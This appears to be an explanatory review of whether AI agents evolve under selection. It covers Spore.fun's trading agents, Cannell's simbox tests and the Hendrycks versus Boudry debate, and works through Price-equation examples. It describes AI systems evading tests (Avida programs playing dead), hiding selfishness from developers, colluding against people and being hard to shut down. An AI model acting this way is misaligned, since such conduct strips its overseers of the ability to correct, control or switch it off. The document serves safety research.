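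The agents also faced hostile traders known as snipers, some of them automated. Snipers watched the wallets that funded new agents and bought up each new coin as soon as it appeared, leaving little for anyone else. The developers responded by splitting the money among seven trial launches, and later by launching coins in stages and abandoning any that attracted suspicious buyers. Hu and Rong describe this as a coevolutionary arms race, but programmers wrote the defences, much as the players of Darwin rewrote their programs between rounds in 1961.

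Adam and Eve began with identical code, but within two weeks they disagreed about a developer's proposal to add "community DNA" to their offspring. Adam posted that it wanted no human-interaction features in its children, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to chance and to the agents' memories of their conversations, not to any intention. X users also found they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times. A safety test of the shared code before launch would have missed both effects because they resulted from what happened after launch.

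The agents were fairly easy to stop, although the project's publicity called them sovereign. The developers kept a kill switch, and X limited each account to 2,400 posts a day and could suspend accounts it considered manipulative. These controls depend on people being willing to use them, and an agent that could pay for computers in several places and reach its buyers through other channels would be harder to shut down.

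### Creativity against control

An experimenter who wants new inventions has to give the search some freedom, which makes its products harder to control. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain the problem by separating three things that can come apart:

- **The ideal objective** is what the experimenter hopes to get, which normally includes not causing harm.
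- **The explicit incentives** are what the search actually rewards.
- **The agent incentives** are what the resulting agents pursue, if they are capable of learning.

In ordinary machine learning, what a researcher wants is usually close to what the training rewards. For example, a researcher who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. But someone who hopes a digital world will produce intelligence may reward only survival and reproduction, with no explicit reward for intelligence or safety.

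Humans show the second gap too. Evolution rewarded reproduction, but it gave people desires such as hunger and lust, which only tended to help with reproduction in the past. People now overeat, and they have sex using birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues do not consider this gap entirely bad, because justice, art and much else that people value would be a waste of effort for anyone who cared only about having descendants. A designer might even want agents to value things that the selection rule does not reward.

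The human example is not very reassuring, though, because agents that depart from their original incentives may not end up with values that people share. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent can be extremely capable while pursuing almost any goal, however pointless. They think the outcome may depend on how inevitable it was that evolution would produce morality like ours, and on whether there are moral truths that any rational agent would discover, but both questions remain open.

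Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, derive a more general worry from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Since an open-ended system must keep producing novelty, nobody can tell at the start whether all its later products will be safe. An agent that passes a safety test may also keep changing until the result no longer applies. Agents that each try to avoid harm may even push one another into a situation where harming others is the only way to keep up.

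*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes that researchers must deal with these problems before large-scale deployment. It argues that existing safety frameworks, which suit fixed systems with defined tasks, are unlikely to be enough.

The argument from unpredictability is weaker than it may appear, because safety requires predicting only one property of a product. Observers can't predict which program the next round of Digital Red Queen will produce, but they can be confident that it will not run outside Core War. The argument is much stronger when the information itself is dangerous, as in Sheth and colleagues' example of a scientific discovery system that produces a recipe for a new virus. The same definition also requires an open-ended system to be learnable, so observers should get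 better at predicting it as they study it.

But they may not learn fast enough. Sheth and colleagues propose that a system can have at most two of speed, novelty and safety. For example, checking every new drug candidate carefully slows the search. They support this claim with examples rather than a proof, but it is plausible wherever people have to do the checking.

### The case for guiding the search

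Supporters of open-ended search argue that fixed goals hold AI back. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system in which a self-improving agent and the evaluator that scores it evolve together. With a fixed test, improvement slows once the agent has learned everything the test can detect. An evaluator that keeps changing might also be harder to fool than Ofria's original test in Avida, but people would have to make sure it still measured what they cared about.

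Sheth and colleagues list scientific discovery and robots that teach themselves new skills among the possible benefits of open-ended search. It can also generate varied attacks on a language model, which its developers use to make the model more robust. Sheth and colleagues add that language models can guide a search because they have learned something from human writing about what people find interesting and desirable.

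Animal breeding is further evidence that people can steer what evolution has produced. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that wolves became dogs, and that breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But they also note that an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and that cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The fox breeders chose the parents of each generation for a trait they could observe, whereas nobody controlled what the toads did after their release. The successes therefore support guiding evolution in a closed world more than letting it run in an open one.

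Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations, but suggest experiments that would show how much control is possible. One is to run an open-ended search for a while, make several copies of it, and let each continue with different random numbers. If the copies end up with similar agents, the outcome is at least predictable. Another uses the grid of behaviours from MAP-Elites to test whether the search can fill certain cells with excellent examples without ever producing a good example of a forbidden kind.

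### Testing agents in sealed worlds

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposed using simulated worlds to test whether a design for human-level AI is safe. A "simbox" would hold a society of agents that are born, learn, compete and die without discovering that their world is a simulation. Human judges would watch how the agents treated one another and could inspect their thoughts. Because the judges' scores would never enter the simulation, the agents could not learn to please the judges.

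The most ambitious test would come at the end, when one agent had won enough power to decide the fate of its world. It might have to choose between giving up its life to revive all the others and ruling forever without them. Cannell also suggests letting the defeated agents inspect the worlds that different winners created and choose one to be revived in. A design would score well if many agents chose the worlds its winners created.

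Cannell admits that it could be hard to contain an agent of slightly above human ability if it had absorbed much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation. He proposes keeping the agents ignorant by placing them in low-technology worlds, with magic in place of machines, where they would lack even the concept of a computer. He argues that a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE would not have invented modern technology, so a powerful mind without modern knowledge would pose almost no risk of escape.

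This would exclude today's language models, which learn about computers and simulations from their training data. Developers would have to raise new agents from scratch, without any human text that mentioned either. The agents could also learn about them in other ways. Cannell suggests that the simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model, but that model's training data would include what the agents must not learn. He also says that some human participation may be needed to start the first populations, and any participant could reveal something.

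Agents might also behave well because they think somebody is watching, even if they know nothing about computers. Cannell considers religion a bigger problem than escape. An agent that expects a reward in an afterlife has a selfish reason to be kind, so the judges can learn little about its character from its kindness. Most human societies have developed such beliefs. Cannell proposes designing worlds where they do not arise, or where the gods reward something unrelated to kindness.

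It is even harder to predict how the winning design will behave in the real world. In most cases only a score would leave the simbox, and developers would use the design to build a new agent that would learn about computers, money and its own origins. Cannell himself argues that a mind's upbringing largely determines what it becomes. If so, the behavior of an agent raised in a simulated world of wizards may be a poor guide to that of an agent with the same design that has read the internet.

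Ecoffet and colleagues propose studying a simpler version of this problem by evolving agents in one simulator, then moving them to a more accurate one that stands in for reality. Such an experiment would take few resources and could show whether good behaviour survives a change in physics. To test Cannell's proposal, researchers would also have to change what the agents know, including whether they know that the first world was a simulation.

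## Do the simulations tell us how real AI systems will evolve?

AI systems could evolve in the real world even if nothing escapes from a simulation. Companies copy and modify the systems that do well and abandon the rest. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this is natural selection and will probably make AI selfish. If so, Tierra's parasites and the Avida programs that played dead may be early examples of what to expect.

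### Five premises

The first three premises are the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, applied to AI:

1. AI systems vary, because companies, armies and individuals adapt them to different purposes.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs and imitate their competitors.
3. Some systems spread more than others.
4. Competition between companies and between states is strong enough to decide which systems survive, whatever their makers intended.
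5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of people. It requires no ill will, or any intention at all.

The first three premises are easy to accept. For the fourth, Hendrycks points out that developers gave up programs with rules people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, for neural networks that perform better but are much harder to understand. In his hypothetical wartime example, leaders may well give their weapons more autonomy despite seeing a 10% chance of losing control, because they expect certain defeat otherwise.

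To illustrate the fifth premise, he compares an AI told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second AI can do everything the first can and more, so it will usually achieve more for its owner. Similarly, a company is less likely to switch off an AI that runs its daily operations than one it can easily do without.

Hendrycks doubts that the usual mechanisms of cooperation would protect people. He argues that reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer, and AIs might eventually have little to gain from people. Kin selection would lead AIs to favour one another, since they would be more closely related to each other than to humans. Once people contributed nothing useful, groups made up only of AIs would outcompete groups that included people.

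He proposes several safeguards, since each has weaknesses:

| Safeguard | How it would work | Weakness he acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Better objectives | The AI simulates a "moral parliament", in which moral theories get delegates in proportion to how likely people think they are to be true, and follows its decisions | An AI may behave well in training and differently afterwards |
| Internal checks | An "artificial conscience" blocks harmful actions, and other neural networks inspect the AI | Selection favours AIs that get round the checks |
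| An AI "Leviathan" | Cooperating AIs, with human help, restrain any AI that seeks too much power | It fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined, or if the AIs collude against people |
| Regulation and treaties | Governments approve AI systems as they approve aircraft, and agree to limit risks | Governments may themselves use AI dangerously |

He also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs spread.

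### Domesticated AI

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, since dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring. But breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they often kill a dog that attacks people or prevent it from breeding, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich conclude that the fifth premise is true of blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners, but not of every process that meets Lewontin's conditions.

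Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI is domesticated. Developers built GPT-5 themselves rather than letting GPT-4 make altered copies of itself that competed with one another. They also had some idea of what their changes would do, could redesign large parts at once, and could borrow from other companies. All of this makes AI development less like evolution in the wild.

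A technology can also become safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on safety, and security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. Hendrycks also cites aviation as a model for AI regulation, so the two sides largely agree that rules can change what competition rewards.

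An intelligent AI might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich respond that an AI would only want to do this if it were already selfish, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be responsible, AIs would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without their designers managing to stop it.

They do not claim that domesticated AI would be safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. They also agree that AIs reproducing without supervision and competing for resources would be a grave danger.

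### Who is the breeder in a market?

People can control every step of a process without controlling its outcome. Fishers who each decide how much to catch can together empty the sea, even though none of them decided to. Similarly, every AI company might prefer to move more cautiously but lose customers if it did so alone.

The comparison with aviation also has a weakness, which is that passengers care about safety because they die if the plane crashes, whereas someone who buys an AI agent may profit when it harms others, for example by misleading a supplier. Courts and regulators can make misconduct expensive, but a state that fears losing a war has a reason not to restrict its own weapons. Buyers and generals would still be choosing what they wanted, so this kind of selection would not be blind, but it could spread deceptive or aggressive AI without anyone choosing the overall result.

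People who select digital agents can also fail to get what they want, as Charles Ofria did when Avida's programs played dead in his test. The programs had no selfish motives to hide, so functional deception can begin without a selfish agent. But Ofria noticed the problem and eventually fixed it, which also supports Boudry and Friederich's point that designers respond to what they find.

### How much correction is enough?

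The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis for his argument, makes it possible to state the disagreement more exactly. Let z be an agent's level of some trait, w its number of copies or successors, and w̄ the average of w. The change in the average trait over one generation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The first term of the Price equation is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The second covers differences between agents and their successors, including any changes that developers make. Hendrycks expects the first term to be positive for selfishness. Buyers and regulators could make it negative, and developers can offset it by retraining agents, which changes the second term.

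Suppose half of all agents break rules when they benefit from it, and that this makes them spread 10% faster. Without correction, their share rises from 50% to 52.4% in one generation. If developers find and correct 10% of the rule-breakers in that new generation, the share falls to 47.1%.

If developers correct only 5% of rule-breakers in each generation, the share of rule-breakers settles at 45%. To eliminate rule-breaking, developers would have to correct more than one rule-breaker in 11, or more than one in three if breaking rules gave a 50% advantage. So imperfect control can be enough when the advantage is small. Concealment makes control harder because developers have to find rule-breakers before they can correct them.

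### What the 2026 debate added

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, distinguish two kinds of scenario. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Tierra supports this, but "reliably" is too strong, because stealing stayed rare in the machine-code world of Jha and colleagues, although programs there still erased one another.

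Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers several of the trio's objections. One objection is that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which did not affect how easy the animals were to control, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which does. He points out that chess programs far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can run code and spend money.

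Another objection is that no single breeder controls models that anyone can download, copy and modify. Boudry replies that thousands of people bred dogs and crops independently, and that breeders' different tastes make it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one selfish type. But if most of AI's breeders want profit or attention, their choices may push it in the same direction.

The trio also warn that imperfect attempts to remove evolving AI would favour the variants best at surviving them. Boudry agrees that AIs reproducing in the wild would be hard to eradicate, but he expects a lasting arms race, like the one with computer viruses, rather than a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. In Tierra, however, the hyper-parasites wiped out the parasites they exploited.

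In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. For example, a failure that occurs once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but would occur about ten times a day in a system used ten million times daily.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Copying alone would not be enough, since the computer viruses of the 1980s copied themselves but did not evolve.

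In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genes. He adds that a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving people, because its future spread does not depend on how well it deceives them.

That is less clearly true of agents that learn from experience. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes how an agent might learn to give customers unnecessary refunds because its memory associates refunds with high satisfaction ratings. The habit survives because of those ratings, even though the company never wanted it. Selection may therefore act on habits within an agent as well as on whole agents.

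The practical disagreement is now fairly small. Both sides fear uncontrolled reproduction, but they disagree about how close it is. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The trio go further, according to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, and want centralised human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Such control would be hard to reconcile with models that anyone may copy and modify.

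### Do today's agents resemble the simulated ones?

Whether an AI system can evolve depends on more than the model. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking each deployment for five properties:

- it can copy itself or start new agents on its own;
- changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to successors;
- something creates variation, such as agents rewriting their own instructions;
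- rewards, ratings, sales or survival favour some variants;
- it can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computers.

Some agents already revise their own prompts, skills and memory while they work. But most commercial agents are not independent enough to copy themselves and pay for the computers they run on. The agents of Spore.fun came closer to this, but only 14 ever existed.

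Even an agent with all five properties might evolve differently from those in the simulations. These are the main features that would have to match:

| Feature | In the simulations | For agents deployed today | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Survival in the world, or a fixed score | Developers, customers and regulators, whose criteria change | Poor for Tierra, better for worlds with a score |
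| What is inherited | Usually one parent's code, with random changes | Weights, data, code, prompts and memories, often changed on purpose and shared between lineages | Partial |
| How agents meet | Usually at random or as neighbours | Through services that people design, often as copies of one model | Poor |
| Whether defection destroys shared resources | In some worlds | Sometimes, but the losses often fall on outsiders | Depends on the setting |
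| Number of generations | Hundreds to millions | A few model releases a year, but possibly many changes to memory a day | Poor for models, closer for memories |

The simulations may not continue to match real AI systems in how selection works. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people will at least initially decide which AI lineages receive computing power. As AI systems do more of the work of designing their successors, people could have less say in those decisions. Boudry and Friederich think advanced AIs would then plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. The AIs might still plan it around goals that people do not share.

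How long a takeover lasts depends on the length of a generation. At a 1% advantage, a takeover needs 920 generations, which would last 230 years with a new model every three months but 38 days with hourly revisions to an agent's memory. Deliberate changes can also be much faster than selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* warns that AIs able to improve themselves may more quickly reach the behaviour that a mistaken test rewards, without correcting the mistake.

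The results on cooperation are especially hard to transfer. Most of those experiments test whether agents in one population cooperate with one another, but people want to know whether AI will cooperate with humans. Two AIs that help each other might do so at a person's expense. Under Hamilton's rule, selection would favour such help if it acted on copies of one model, because copies are as closely related as agents can be.

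Research on different species that depend on each other is therefore a better guide. Ray's two program fragments in Tierra formed a stable partnership because neither could reproduce alone. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI lineages whose reproduction depends on how people respond to them. People can make evolution favour AI that benefits them, but only if they direct their help towards behaviour that serves human interests. They may lose this influence, for example if AI stops needing human help.

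Large thefts in the machine-code world could leave the thief with too little energy to copy itself. A commercial agent that defrauds a customer does not usually lose computing power. It is worse off only if someone discovers the fraud and penalises the agent or its owner. The rarity of stealing in the machine-code world is therefore a poor reason to expect commercial agents to be honest.

A result is more likely to carry over to real AI systems if it depends on few details of the simulated world. Exact shares of cooperators and defectors depend on payoffs, memory and the order of events. The Avida programs needed only variation, inheritance and a test that differed from normal use to evolve ways of evading that test. Developers who repeatedly modify an AI and keep the versions that pass their tests can create the same conditions, even if no AI copies itself.

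### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could use public collections of downloadable models to measure the first term of the Price equation. They could test each model for deception or resistance to shutdown, then count how many later models developers built from it. If the more deceptive models had more descendants than others of similar ability, age and price, that would support Hendrycks, and if they had fewer, that would support Boudry and Friederich.

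Hendrycks's case would also be stronger if harmful traits became more common over successive releases despite developers' efforts to remove them, or if products that were hard to switch off displaced equally good ones that were easier to switch off. The domestication view would gain support if harmful traits declined and companies lost customers after safety failures. Boudry cites improving scores on alignment tests as evidence that domestication is working. But scores can also improve because models get better at recognising tests, so the decline would have to show up in ordinary use.

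An AI that copied itself once would do little to settle the debate, since both sides accept that this is possible. A population that kept reproducing without human help, paid for its own computing and became harder to remove after each attempt would be strong evidence that AI had escaped domestication. If developers could trace every variant and reliably withdraw the harmful ones, they would still be in control.

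Researchers need better records to make most of these observations. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and modified models. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly recommends evaluating whole lineages and the updates between versions, because a fault that begins in one version can persist and spread through a series of changes.
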